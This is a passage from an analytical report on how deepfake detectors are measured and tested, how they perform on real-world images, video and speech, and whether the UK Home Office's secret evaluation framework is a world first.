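Both numbers allow a fair comparison of how well detectors separate real from fake, and neither changes with the base rate. But the AUC includes thresholds that no police force would use, and the equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates match, which may suit nobody. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore emphasises the share of fakes a detector catches when its false positive rate is held at 1%. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few fakes at that rate. For the phone,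 even 1% is too high, because it would mean 9,900 false alarms, almost one for every fake.

A buyer also has to choose a threshold, and many will keep the seller's setting. Deshmukh and colleagues found that some detectors were good at ranking fakes above real images but did badly at the default threshold of 0.5. An evaluation could report results both at the seller's setting and at a fixed false positive rate. Phillips didn't say in her answer which threshold the Home Office uses, and nobody could properly interpret the error rates she promised without knowing it.

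Officers may want to read the score as the probability that a file is fake. If a detector is well calibrated, nine out of ten files that score 0.9 will be fake. But calibration on one collection doesn't carry over to another with a different proportion of fakes. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half fake, and an officer then runs it on the phone. Even if its scores for real and fake images follow the same pattern as before, an image that scores 0.9 has only about an 8% chance of being fake, so an officer who told a court it was 90% likely to be fake would be badly wrong.

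Some detectors can decline to answer, which is sensible when a recording is very poor. It also allows cheating, because a product that skips every hard file will look more accurate than one that tries them all. Testers need to apply the same rule to every product and report what share of the files each one answered.

*Face Deepfakes* (2025) notes that comparing detectors across studies is infeasible because some studies report precision and recall (the share of fakes caught) while others report AUC or error rates. Running every product on the same files and reporting the same measures would improve on this, even if the Home Office chose unexciting measures.

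### Which mistake costs more

For child abuse images, calling a real image fake may well be the worse mistake. The national police lead on such material told a January 2025 meeting that the greatest need was for help assessing data from seized devices, according to Science & Technology in Policing. At that stage, officers prioritise and grade the images before they try to identify victims. If officers give low priority to images flagged as fake, wrongly flagging a real one could delay the identification of a child who is still being abused.

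It would make less difference to the case against the phone's owner, because realistic AI-made abuse images are illegal in England and Wales too, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains. Its authors include researchers at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body.

Missing a fake also does harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns that synthetic material diverts forensic resources and that the resulting delays allow some real abuse to continue undetected. On the invented phone, the looser threshold catches 1,500 more fakes than the stricter one but wrongly flags 18,810 more real images. Roughly, then, it would be the better choice only if missing one fake did more harm than wrongly flagging 12 or 13 real images. Few investigators would accept that trade-off if a flag meant setting the image aside.

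They might accept it if someone checked every flagged image, but at ten seconds each, the checks would take about 81 hours at the looser threshold and 25 hours at the stricter one.

An image can be correctly labelled "fake" and still show a real child who may need help. PA Consulting describes composites in which an offender puts a real child into an artificial background, or one child's face on another's body, to hide who the victim is or where the abuse happened. If the test set has only two labels, "fake" counts as a fully correct answer for such an image, but an officer who took it to mean "no victim" would be making a terrible mistake. A useful test would need at least a third label for partly altered images, and would score whether the detector found the altered part.

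The balance is different in fraud. If a bank wrongly suspects that a customer's voice is cloned, it can ring the customer back, which inconveniences them for two minutes. If it misses a clone, the customer may lose their savings. A bank might reasonably set a lower threshold for flagging calls about large transfers than for flagging routine calls. An overall score can't determine those thresholds, because none of the formulas accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

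### Attacks and everyday use

The third official criterion, resilience to adversarial attacks, needs a second round of testing. The tester takes fakes that the detector has already caught, alters them to hide their origin, and runs them again. If the detector caught 95 fakes the first time and only 57 after the changes, the attack worked on 38 of 95, a success rate of 40%. (These numbers are invented too.)

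The result depends heavily on what the tester lets the attacker do. An attacker who can see inside the detector can calculate which pixels to change. An attacker who can only query it will usually do better with 10,000 attempts than with ten. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the attacker's access and number of attempts.

Preparing a separate attack on every product would take a lot of work. Roca and colleagues, whose benchmark Microsoft helped to build, found that images designed to fool one detector sometimes fool others, and they included 250 such images as a ready-made test. Testers can use these to find weak products quickly, but a product that passes may still be vulnerable, since a determined criminal would design an attack for the particular detector that the police use. Roca and colleagues also list cruder methods, which are probably closer to what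 most offenders would try, such as inserting AI-made frames into real footage or lowering the resolution to mask the traces of AI generation.

Testers should also try to make real files look fake to the detector. A man with real abuse images on his phone has a reason to make them look synthetic if he thinks the police will then stop looking for the child. He could run them through an AI editing tool that leaves traces across the whole picture. Testers would need to know how much this kind of deliberate editing raises the false positive rate. They may overlook it because "adversarial attack" usually suggests a fake disguised as real.

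Usability, the last criterion, is the hardest to score with a formula. Speed and the share of files that the software can open are easy to measure, and the latter matters when a phone contains videos in unusual formats. But a fast, accurate detector could still waste officers' time if they had to upload images one by one or couldn't understand the results. The best test would probably be to give two groups of investigators the same mock case, one with the detector and one without, and compare how long they took and what they got wrong. The live event in January 2026 could have been a chance to do this, but nobody has said that the organisers did.

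### What makes a test fair

Even a good scoring formula gives misleading results if the test files are poorly chosen. Because detectors struggle with unfamiliar generators, a test needs to include fakes from generators the detector has never encountered. Roca and colleagues criticise a 2025 benchmark for covering only eight image generators of the kind now dominant, half of them versions of Stable Diffusion. A seller may not want to disclose its training data, which makes it hard to know which generators are new to the detector. One solution is to save a copy of the detector on a fixed date and test it on generators released later.

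Keeping the test files private stops sellers from training on them only if the tester runs the detector on its own computers. If a detector runs only on the seller's servers, the seller receives all the test files and could train the next version on them.

Accidental differences between real and fake files can distort tests as well as training. Deshmukh and colleagues cite research in which detectors appeared highly accurate because of compression and other processing rather than any trace of AI. A careful tester would put real and fake files through the same processing. Filenames matter too, because a chatbot-style model might base its answer on a name like "fake_017".

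Test files should also be in the state in which people receive them. Several apps may have compressed a video before it reaches someone's phone, and someone may have filmed it off another screen. Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* describes a leaked recording in Cambodia that supposedly caught a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer, and background noise and heavy compression made it even harder to analyse. Testers can make several versions of each file, from pristine to heavily degraded, and report the results for each level of quality separately, because an average would hide the point at which a detector stops working.

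Averages can hide differences between people in the same way. Suppose a voice detector wrongly flags 1.5% of real recordings by speakers with common accents, who make up 90% of the test, and 6.5% of real recordings by everyone else. Its overall false positive rate would be only 2%, but speakers in the smaller group would be more than four times as likely to have a genuine recording called fake. A UK test would need Welsh, Polish and Punjabi speakers, as well as a good spread of faces, ages and skin tones.

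Each of these requirements increases the number of files needed. With 21 real images, as in VendorBench-100, a single false alarm moves the false positive rate by almost five percentage points. To be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, the stricter setting on the invented phone, a tester would need about 3,000 real files without one false alarm. Doing this separately for five languages and three levels of compression would take 45,000 files. That number is manageable, since the Home Office had two million files for its 2024 contest, but that collection could not be used to test a detector on Punjabi voice notes if it contained none.

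The labels have to be more reliable than the detector, too. The label is certain for fakes that the tester made, but for images that police have collected, it may rest on an analyst's judgement. If 0.5% of the images labelled "real" were fake, the test would wrongly give a perfect detector a false positive rate of 0.5%. The UK government called ACE's earlier dataset "gold standard", which is a high bar when people are losing the ability to tell real images from fakes.

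A test set also becomes less useful over time, because new generators appear and sellers gradually learn what is in it. But once the tester replaces the files, a higher score than last year's could mean either a better detector or an easier test. To tell which, the tester can keep copies of a few old detectors and run them on each new set. If their scores fall from 90% to 70%, the new files are harder.

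### Testing with illegal images

Police probably need reliable error rates most for child abuse images, but this is also where outsiders can do least to provide them. The law covers AI-made images too, so a company can't lawfully generate its own test set. Other offences cover cartoons and drawings. A tester who sent the images to a seller's servers would risk committing a distribution offence. Someone also has to look at the images to label them, and everyone who does may suffer for it.

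Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a "technology testing defence", which lets the government authorise approved organisations to run tests that would otherwise be illegal. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of an organisation possessing an abuse-image generator in order to test the generator's capabilities. According to Mai and colleagues, the defence also covers intimate images of adults, but it was not yet operational in November 2026.

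Someone testing a detector needs images, and new ones would have to come from a generator like those that offenders use. The same Act makes it an offence to make or possess such a generator, with up to five years in prison, though the offence did not take effect when the Act became law. The Act allows a defence for work to prevent, detect or investigate crime. That defence is mainly about generators, and it isn't clear whether an organisation approved under section 111 could keep the images it produced and use them to test detectors.

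Dstl had tested its own detector of AI-made abuse images by January 2025, so government scientists seem to have already had some way of testing detectors. The published summary doesn't specify which images Dstl used.

Everyone else has to use substitutes. Mai and colleagues list adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children as substitutes for abuse images, and pictures of consenting adults as substitutes for those of intimate image abuse victims. They warn that good results on substitutes may not carry over to the real material. Offenders often adapt a general image generator with small add-on files, which they can train on a few pictures using a home computer. If these files leave different traces from the generator a researcher used to make lawful pictures, a detector that does well in the laboratory could still perform badly on images from a seized phone.

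Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations repeat such tests on real material. A company could then develop its detector on lawful pictures and give a copy to an approved team, which would run it in a secure room and send back only the error rates. The company might learn, for example, that its detector had missed 12% of the fakes, but it couldn't look at them to find out why.

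## How well do detectors do on real-world material?

Detectors make far more mistakes on deepfakes from the internet than on the datasets researchers built to train and test them. In the best published tests, the strongest tools were right about 80% to 95% of the time on images and speech, and less often on video. Many free detectors did little better than chance. These tests cover political fakes and viral posts much better than sexual images or phone fraud, which the Home Office also named as threats.

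### Fakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on files that people had come across and suspected might be fake. Many came from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists and fact-checkers began using in April 2024. Others were posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. People tend to submit files they can't judge for themselves, so both the real and fake files are probably harder to classify than average.

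The researchers ran three standard open-source detectors on each kind of media. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers, using the versions on sale in December 2024. For each kind of media, they published the results of the best commercial model without naming it. The table gives the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Open detectors on older test sets (average AUC) | Open detectors on the 2024 fakes (average AUC) | Best commercial tool on the 2024 fakes (AUC) | Accuracy of that tool |
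|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that the open detectors' scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores they print work out to a fall of 41%. Because guessing scores 0.5, a detector whose score falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, can no longer tell real from fake at all.

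The commercial tools did much better, but the researchers say the tools fell short of human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more. They base that estimate on a recheck of about a tenth of the files, not on a test of analysts. The head of the labelling team disagreed with the first label on 7% of the videos, 8% of the audio and 9% of the images. Two analysts can agree and both be wrong, so this isn't quite a measure of accuracy. The analysts could also search for the original footage and read fact-checks, while a detector had only the file. The comparison does suggest that a trained person with some time and a search engine will usually do better than a detector working from the file alone.

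The audio scores probably overstate the accuracy of the commercial tools, because some of the labels used for scoring depended partly on commercial detectors' own results. When the team couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

After the researchers retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection, the detectors did much better on the rest. The best video detector reached 75% accuracy and the best audio detector 86%, each within three percentage points of the best commercial tool for that medium. So the main advantage of companies selling detectors may be newer training data, which they have to keep paying for.

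The 2024 commercial scores are no longer the best on this collection. BitMind, a company that makes detectors, ran the April 2026 version of its own product on the same fakes, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports an AUC of 0.915 on images and 0.822 on video. Those gains are small, given that BitMind's developers had 16 more months to learn what the fakes of 2024 looked like. BitMind also reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, its product caught only 24% of the fake videos.

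### Political images and videos

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful test of named products. It uses 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, mostly American, posted between 2018 and September 2025. Journalists or fact-checkers had already verified the files. Some were real and had been included because somebody had wrongly called them deepfakes.

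Twelve academic detectors did poorly, with a best AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Three detectors from a US Defense Department research programme did worse, and one of them labelled 99% of the fake images and all of the fake videos as real. That programme has ended, and its detectors may no longer get updates. Any government that develops its own detector, as the UK did with EVITA, would have to keep paying to retrain it.

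The accuracy of nine commercial image detectors ranged from 49% to 94%. Four scored below 65%, although several sellers advertise more than 98%. Lin and colleagues give each detector's accuracy and the share of fakes it missed, which together show how many real files it wrongly flagged. The table lists some of the better-known detectors, plus OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-5, in their September 2025 versions.

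| Tool | Material | Fakes missed | Real files called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Images | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Hive | Images | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Videos | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |
| Hive | Videos | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |
| GPT-5 | Videos | 52 of 141 | 2 of 32 |

Reality Defender was the most accurate on images, at 93.5%, but it labelled one in eight real images as fake. With only 32 real images in the test, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 29%. AI or Not missed about twice as many fakes but labelled only one real image as fake. It might suit a picture editor who worries more about rejecting a genuine photograph than about publishing a fake, but the test included too few real images to choose between the two detectors with any confidence.

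The video results are much worse. A program that called every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, which is better than any of the three commercial video tools managed. AI or Not would have told a newsroom that more than half of its genuine footage was fake. Hive let through two fakes in three. (Lin and colleagues write that Hive tends to call real videos fake, but their own figures only fit the opposite.)

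GPT-5 separated real from fake videos better than the commercial tools did, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78 for Hive, the best of them. Lin and colleagues note that paid chatbots can search the web, so GPT-5 may have found articles debunking some of these fakes. Searching is a good way to check a video of a president, but it would not help with a video of somebody's boss.

These products have all had more than a year of updates since, so the ranking is probably out of date. But a newer comparison suggests that the general order has lasted, at least for images. Deshmukh and colleagues compared five commercial services, seven chatbot-style models and 24 open-source detectors, and found in July 2026 that the typical commercial service did best and the typical open-source detector worst. There were exceptions. The best open-source detector, for example, ranked fakes above real images more reliably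 than any of the chatbots.

DSIT's market report, researched by the firm PUBLIC, also found that accuracy often drops significantly in real use, according to *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (2026), a summary by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies. Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector* quotes the report on "variability in accuracy metrics and testing datasets", which makes products hard to compare. PUBLIC relied on a literature review, conversations with experts and a survey of suppliers, so its report supports the test findings but adds no new test results. It also helps to explain why a police force can't simply look up the best product. Of the suppliers, 83% are micro or small businesses, and few of those can afford a large independent trial.

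### Videos from current generators

Free detectors do worst on videos that recent generators have made from scratch. Shykula and colleagues tested nine of them on 271 real clips and 2,420 fake clips from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The clips last five seconds and show settings such as press briefings and studio interviews. The detectors' AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. The same nine had scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on an older style of fake, mostly face swaps and animated portraits. The detector that scored highest on those older fakes scored 0.50 on the newer clips.

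Much of this failure comes from old training data. When the researchers retrained GenD, the best of the nine detectors, on HunyuanVideo clips, its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo, but stayed at about 0.70 on Kling. Because results vary this much between generators, a buyer would want to see a separate score for each.

The test also left out commercial products that the Home Office could buy, and their makers presumably retrain them more often. It shows only what a journalist might get from software downloaded for free.

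None of these collections concentrates on sexual deepfakes. Lin and colleagues warn that intimate images and corporate fraud may spread through different channels from political fakes. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), subtitled "We Built Detectors for a Threat That Didn't Arrive", cites a South Korean education ministry count of 799 students and 31 teachers victimised by deepfakes in one year. Unlike footage of a press briefing, a fake nude of a pupil is usually a still picture, with an altered body and often an untouched face. Chandra and colleagues found that video detectors were 17% less accurate when the manipulation was somewhere other than the face. A tool that scores well on political fakes may not do as well on fake nudes of pupils.

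### Speech

Speech detectors have the best published results. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared a detector with 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The fakes came from 138 speech generators and voice converters, including recent commercial ones. The detector was right 94.5% of the time. It was least accurate, at about 84%, on two families of generator. One of these, which works like a chatbot but produces sound instead of text, is now the dominant kind of open-source voice generator.

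The detector may do worse in practice. The fakes came largely from public collections, and its training data was also partly public, so it may have trained on voices similar to some of those in the test. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and detectors.) *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports results from 2022 in which detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard test set had equal error rates above 50%, worse than guessing, on recordings from elsewhere. According to the same paper, existing benchmarks lacked speech from the generators of 2024 and 2025, a gap that Müller and Choong have since partly filled.

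Buyers at least have more detectors to choose from. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes an October 2026 leaderboard of 28 speech detectors, 18 of them commercial products from 16 sellers. The account comes from Neural Defend, the seller in first place, but an outside company, Podonos, ran the leaderboard. Podonos marks which speed figures it measured itself and which the sellers sent in, so it has been more open than the Home Office has been so far.

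### Compression, music and telephone lines

Files lose detail as people share them, and this reduces a detector's accuracy more when the file was clean to begin with. BitMind ran its product on a large set of images from Sumsub, an identity-checking company. The AUC was 0.94 on the original images, 0.86 after JPEG compression and 0.80 after shrinking. Given pairs of one real and one fake image, the detector rated the real one as more likely to be fake in about 6 of every 100 pairs of originals, and in 20 of every 100 after shrinking.

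When Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred, rotated and recoloured their political files, the AUC changed by less than 10% for most detectors. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the files had already been through social media and had little fine detail left to lose. About 40% of the images were down to 480p, roughly the sharpness of an old DVD.

Even after Chandra and colleagues retrained the audio detectors on real-world material, accuracy was about 8% lower on clips with background noise and 18% lower on clips with music. The detectors missed many more fakes when music was playing, which matters because many TikTok clips, both real and fake, have music. Captions cut the accuracy of the retrained image detectors by 9%. The video detectors' accuracy fell by 31% on videos with both real and fake faces.

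It is harder to judge from these studies how well detectors would catch a cloned voice on the telephone. The audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024 has an average sampling rate of nearly 45 kHz, or about 45,000 measurements of the sound every second, while a traditional phone line carries 8,000. Much of the high-pitched detail that a detector could use on a downloaded clip is therefore lost in a phone call, as it is when somebody plays a clip through a loudspeaker and records it again. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* also points out that most speech detectors are designed for complete recordings, but a bank clerk needs a warning while the customer is still talking. An accuracy of 94.5% on complete recordings is therefore encouraging for an investigator with a saved voicemail, but only weak evidence that a detector would work in a call centre.

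Conditions can differ in many other ways. *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*, by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that 18 factors affect accuracy, from how developers process the data to how they train and test the model. People who try to fool a detector can lower its accuracy further.

### Languages and skin colour

The published evidence on fairness is thin. Müller and Choong used only English. Chandra and colleagues found that the retrained audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on other languages than on English, which makes up nearly four fifths of the collection. That gap is smaller than the one for music, but it is an average over dozens of languages and could be far larger for some, so it is little guide to how well the detectors work for Welsh, Polish or Punjabi speakers in Britain.

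For images, Chandra and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy by skin colour. However, they acknowledge that the open image detectors were so close to guessing on this collection that they had little accuracy to lose on any group. Because a fairness test is informative only when a detector works reasonably well for at least one group, this result is weak evidence that the detectors are fair.

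### People, with and without a detector

Most people are bad at spotting deepfakes. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with audio, at 62%.

British adults seem no different. IT Brief UK reports that about a thousand of them judged 16 pictures and videos, half of which were real, in a test commissioned by the identity-checking company Veriff. The best score was 14, and only five people got 13 or more. About 11 in a thousand would do that well by guessing at random, so there was no sign of a talented minority whom a police force could recruit. The participants also knew in advance that some of the material was fake, whereas fraudsters don't warn the people they target.

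Shykula and colleagues' volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6% of the clips from current generators. This result is better than the researchers' description of it as barely above chance, because the volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake. Someone guessing "fake" that often would have caught only 24% of the fakes. Counting real and fake clips equally, the volunteers were right about 64% of the time. They caught about 75% of the older fakes, so the newer generators have made fakes harder to spot.

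People also make different mistakes from detectors. The students caught 77% of the videos from Grok, while eight of the nine free detectors did worse than chance on them. The detectors did better than the students on the animated stills, which the students couldn't tell from real clips. Müller and Choong found a similar difference with speech, where commercial voices were hardest for people but not for the detector.

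There is some evidence that a person and a detector together can do better than either alone. Groh and colleagues tested 15,016 people on videos in 2022 and found them about as accurate as a leading detector of the time. People who could also see the detector's prediction did better, but a wrong prediction often made their judgement worse. The study used older fakes and an older detector, but the effect of wrong predictions is still worrying for anyone who plans to rely on a human check, because the person meant to catch the detector's errors may adopt them.

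People have become readier to believe that a genuine voice is synthetic, which may make a detector's false alarms especially persuasive. In 2021, listeners in an earlier version of Müller and Choong's game correctly recognised 73% of real recordings. In the 2026 study, listeners recognised only 64%, although they caught almost as many fakes as before. Players who learned the right answer after every clip improved slightly with practice, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15.

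### Which jobs the tools can do

A detector can help a fact-checker who has a suspicious image, but a "fake" result can be much more reliable than a "real" one. When the best commercial image tool in Deepfake-Eval-2024 labelled an image fake, it was right 99% of the time. But it missed 29% of the fakes, and roughly 63% of the images in the collection were fake, so about a third of the images it labelled real were actually fake. A fact-checker who got a "real" result from that tool would still have to look for the original photograph.

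The same tool would be a poor choice for deleting posts automatically. If one image in a hundred on a social network were a deepfake, only about four in ten of the images it flagged would be deepfakes at the same error rates, so the network would delete more genuine pictures than fakes. It could reasonably use the flags to decide which images its moderators look at first.

Sorting is also the most promising use for the police. An investigator with thousands of saved voice messages could start with those that a good speech detector scores highest, and would save a lot of time even if one flag in several were wrong. But the investigator couldn't safely delete the rest unheard or present the score in court as proof.

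On the published results, video detectors aren't ready even for much of the sorting. A tool that flags 19 of 32 genuine videos would give investigators too many false alarms, and one that misses 93 of 141 fakes would give them false confidence that the videos had been properly checked. Retrained detectors have done far better on some generators, so a current commercial product may be good enough. The police would need to test it on recent video before buying it.

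There is even less evidence on how well detectors work on child sexual abuse images. Tests on political pictures and studio interviews are a poor guide to how detectors will perform on material from a seized phone, and few outsiders can lawfully test them on real abuse images.

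## Is the framework a world first, and should it stay secret?

The UK was not the first government to test deepfake detectors. Contests for detecting synthetic speech date from 2015, and by 2017 the US government was paying for tests of software that finds altered photographs. The UK government said its "world-first deepfake detection evaluation framework" would cover "all types of detection tools and technologies". That breadth may well be new, but outsiders can't confirm it because the Home Office refuses to publish the framework.

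### Earlier and parallel tests

The longest-running series is ASVspoof, which an international group of speech researchers has held every two or three years since 2015. At first they used fakes meant to fool systems that recognise bank customers by voice. In 2021 they added a section for deepfake speech in general, with recordings compressed as they might be online. Entrants train their detectors on one set of recordings, then score another set without knowing which are fake. In 2019, most of the speech generators used for the second set were not used for the first, so the contest already tested how detectors cope with unfamiliar generators. Afterwards, the organisers publish the recordings, the correct answers and the error rates, but identify the teams only by codes.

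The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a media forensics programme in 2016, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the programme's tests. Teams had to decide whether someone had altered a photograph or video and mark the altered area, and later rounds included AI-generated images. NIST published its test plans and scoring software, and let outside researchers apply for the data. DARPA has since run an open contest for models that detect synthetic media.

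Facebook's 2019 to 2020 contest was for video. According to Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2025 Deepfake Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2025), the collection had more than 120,000 clips of 3,426 paid actors, with faces changed by eight methods. Facebook released the clips to researchers and published the scores. The top score on the public leaderboard was about 83%, but the winner scored only about 65% on the hidden videos, partly because those videos were more varied. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence write that the contest produced "few actionable insights", which seems harsh, because anyone choosing a detector by its score on public files could learn a lot from that drop.

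All three were mainly for research. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products that companies already sell, which is closer to what the Home Office has in mind. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tests software that checks people's identities online, usually by comparing a selfie with a passport or driving licence. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally* describes the test site, a Maryland laboratory that staff can rearrange to simulate real conditions. The early rounds covered matching faces, spotting forged documents, and catching people who hold a photograph or mask up to the camera. In *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, Kimery (2026) reported in September that the department was widening the tests to include deepfakes. This was seven months after the UK's announcement, so the deepfake part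 of RIVR doesn't contradict the Home Office's claim to be first.

Another NIST project does count against the claim to be a world first. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes a programme for evaluating deepfake detectors in forensic work. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning the programme into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. By that September, the Home Office had its own evaluation tool, which Phillips called a potential global standard, but it didn't announce the framework until February 2026.

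NIST's design is similar to what police would want from the UK framework. Detectors train on older kinds of fake and are then tested on both older and newer ones, including some that are blurred or compressed. The planned guidelines call for testing on "dirty" evidence, such as poor surveillance footage and files that have been through social media. They also call for retesting after every software update, because an update that improves a detector on new fakes can make it worse on old ones.

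The UK's version is broader than any of these because it is meant to compare finished products on images, video and audio, for harms ranging from fake nudes to fraud, and then show industry what to expect of a detector. ASVspoof covers only speech, Facebook's contest covered only video of people's faces, and RIVR covers only identity checks. NIST's forensic project is for examiners, and its benchmark would be voluntary.

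The Home Office could also test commercial products on real child sexual abuse images, which no open contest can do. But the government hasn't said that the framework includes such a test.

It is therefore an exaggeration to call the framework "world-first" for testing detectors. It might be the first national programme to cover so many kinds of deepfake, but only if the Home Office has built what it described.

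### International standards

There was also room for an international standard. In 2025, Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence found few formal standards or certificates for deepfake detection products, and none designed specifically for software that sorts files into real and fake. The existing standards cover neighbouring problems:

- ISO/IEC 30107 is for testing whether an identity check can tell a live face from a photograph, mask or screen held up to the camera.
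- CEN/TS 18099, a European specification from November 2024, is for injection attacks, in which a criminal bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video straight into the identity check.
- ISO/IEC 4213 is a general guide to measuring how well AI sorts things into categories. Its formulas work as well for spam filters as for deepfake detectors.

An international version of the injection-attack specification was in preparation, and its working group expected a stable draft by January 2026. Laboratories had already begun to certify products against the European version.

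A bank could therefore ask for a certificate for the selfie check in its app, but a detective with a suspicious voicemail had no equivalent. Even the bank's certificate for catching injected video wouldn't show how often the software recognised a deepfake that a fraudster had sent to a customer. A good UK standard for testing detectors could fill that gap, but only if other countries could read it.

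### The refusal to publish

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the Home Office would publish "an evaluation of the deepfake detection framework". Phillips replied on 17 February that the framework was a "security‑sensitive tool". She wrote that publishing it could reveal information that adversaries would use "to bypass or undermine defensive measures", so it "will not be published".

This answer is slightly odd, because the MP had asked for an evaluation and Phillips refused to release the framework. Taken literally, her answer still allows the Home Office to publish results, or a summary of how it got them, without releasing the framework itself. She may have meant to rule these out too, but she didn't say so.

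The UK government wrote two days later that the results, "once complete", would set new standards for industry, but it gave no completion date. By early December 2026, no results, summary or draft standard seems to have appeared. DSIT's market report from March 2026 is a separate study, commissioned in late 2024, of supply, demand and growth in the detection business. The list of criteria that Phillips gave Parliament is still the most detailed public description of how the framework works.

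The silence became more awkward on 1 December, when the government rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians. According to Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, it did so partly because there was no failsafe way to tell when someone had made content with AI. Published research supports ministers on that. But the framework is supposed to measure how reliably detectors can tell, and the public has no way of knowing whether ministers had seen its results or were relying on the published studies.

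### What secrecy protects

A fraudster with a full copy of the framework could look for what its tests leave out. If they included 30 video generators, he could use another one. If they included compressed videos but not videos filmed off a screen, he could film his that way. He would still have to get past the detector, but he would know which conditions the tests had missed. One skilled person could work this out and post the settings for everyone else.

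Detailed results could be even more useful to someone making deepfakes. Suppose the Home Office published a table showing that a particular police force's detector misses 60% of videos from one generator. Investigators would want to know that, but it would also help forgers choose which generator to use.

Companies that sell detectors also have a reason to study the tests. Even without the test files, a list of the generators may be enough to give a seller an advantage. Raza and colleagues found that detectors do much better on fakes from generators they have trained on. A company that knew the list could make thousands of fakes with each generator, train its detector on them and get an excellent score without getting better at spotting other fakes. Police would then buy the product best prepared for the test. Microsoft's own benchmark has this problem because anyone can download it.

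The Home Office also can't recall a document once criminals have downloaded it, so officials who are unsure how much harm a detail could do have a decent reason to wait. If they keep too much back, they can release more next year.

These are good arguments for hiding the test files, the list of generators and the scores for each generator, but weaker ones for hiding everything. A fraudster can often buy the same detector as the police, or use a free trial, and keep changing his video until it passes. Attackers in Microsoft's experiment often succeeded this way without an evaluation framework to help them. Secrecy gives more protection when the public can't get the detector, as with one that government scientists built for police use.

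Criminals would also probably gain little from learning that a product wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings, or that the Home Office tested it on 5,000 of them. They already know that detectors make mistakes, and neither number would help them cause one.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can only find mistakes in work they can read. The detector studies by Lin and colleagues and by Chandra and colleagues each contain a mistake that any careful reader can correct, because the researchers published their numbers. If Home Office staff made a similar mistake and the framework stayed secret, a police force could buy the wrong product and never find out why it performed badly.

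Poor test data would be even harder to spot. A framework with hardly any Welsh or Punjabi speech could produce a precise but misleading error rate for a police force in Cardiff or Bradford. The outside experts who helped build the tests may be best placed to notice, and some of them work for companies with products to sell, including Microsoft.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to set a standard for industry. If the government told social media companies to catch 90% of deepfakes while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of real posts, they would need to know which deepfakes it meant, because a detector might meet that target on clean images from familiar generators and fail badly on compressed video. The test files could stay secret, as an exam paper does when pupils prepare from a published syllabus, but companies would need to know what kinds of file were in the test, what condition they were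 in, and how the Home Office counted errors.

Foreign governments would have the same difficulty. Phillips promised to "share best practice, exchange technical insights" and promote aligned approaches with international partners, so some of them may see the framework in private. That could help close allies run similar tests, but it wouldn't make the framework a global standard like the ISO documents, which a company in Brazil or a court in Kenya can buy and read.

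Courts have the most practical need for error rates. Suppose a woman gives the police a recording of her former partner threatening her, and he claims she cloned his voice. A detector finds no sign of a fake. The jury can't tell how much weight to give that result without knowing how often the detector misses cloned voices in recordings of similar quality. Under the Criminal Practice Directions in England and Wales, judges should consider whether an expert has properly allowed for a method's margin of uncertainty. An expert who has only the seller's advertised accuracy can't allow for it very well.

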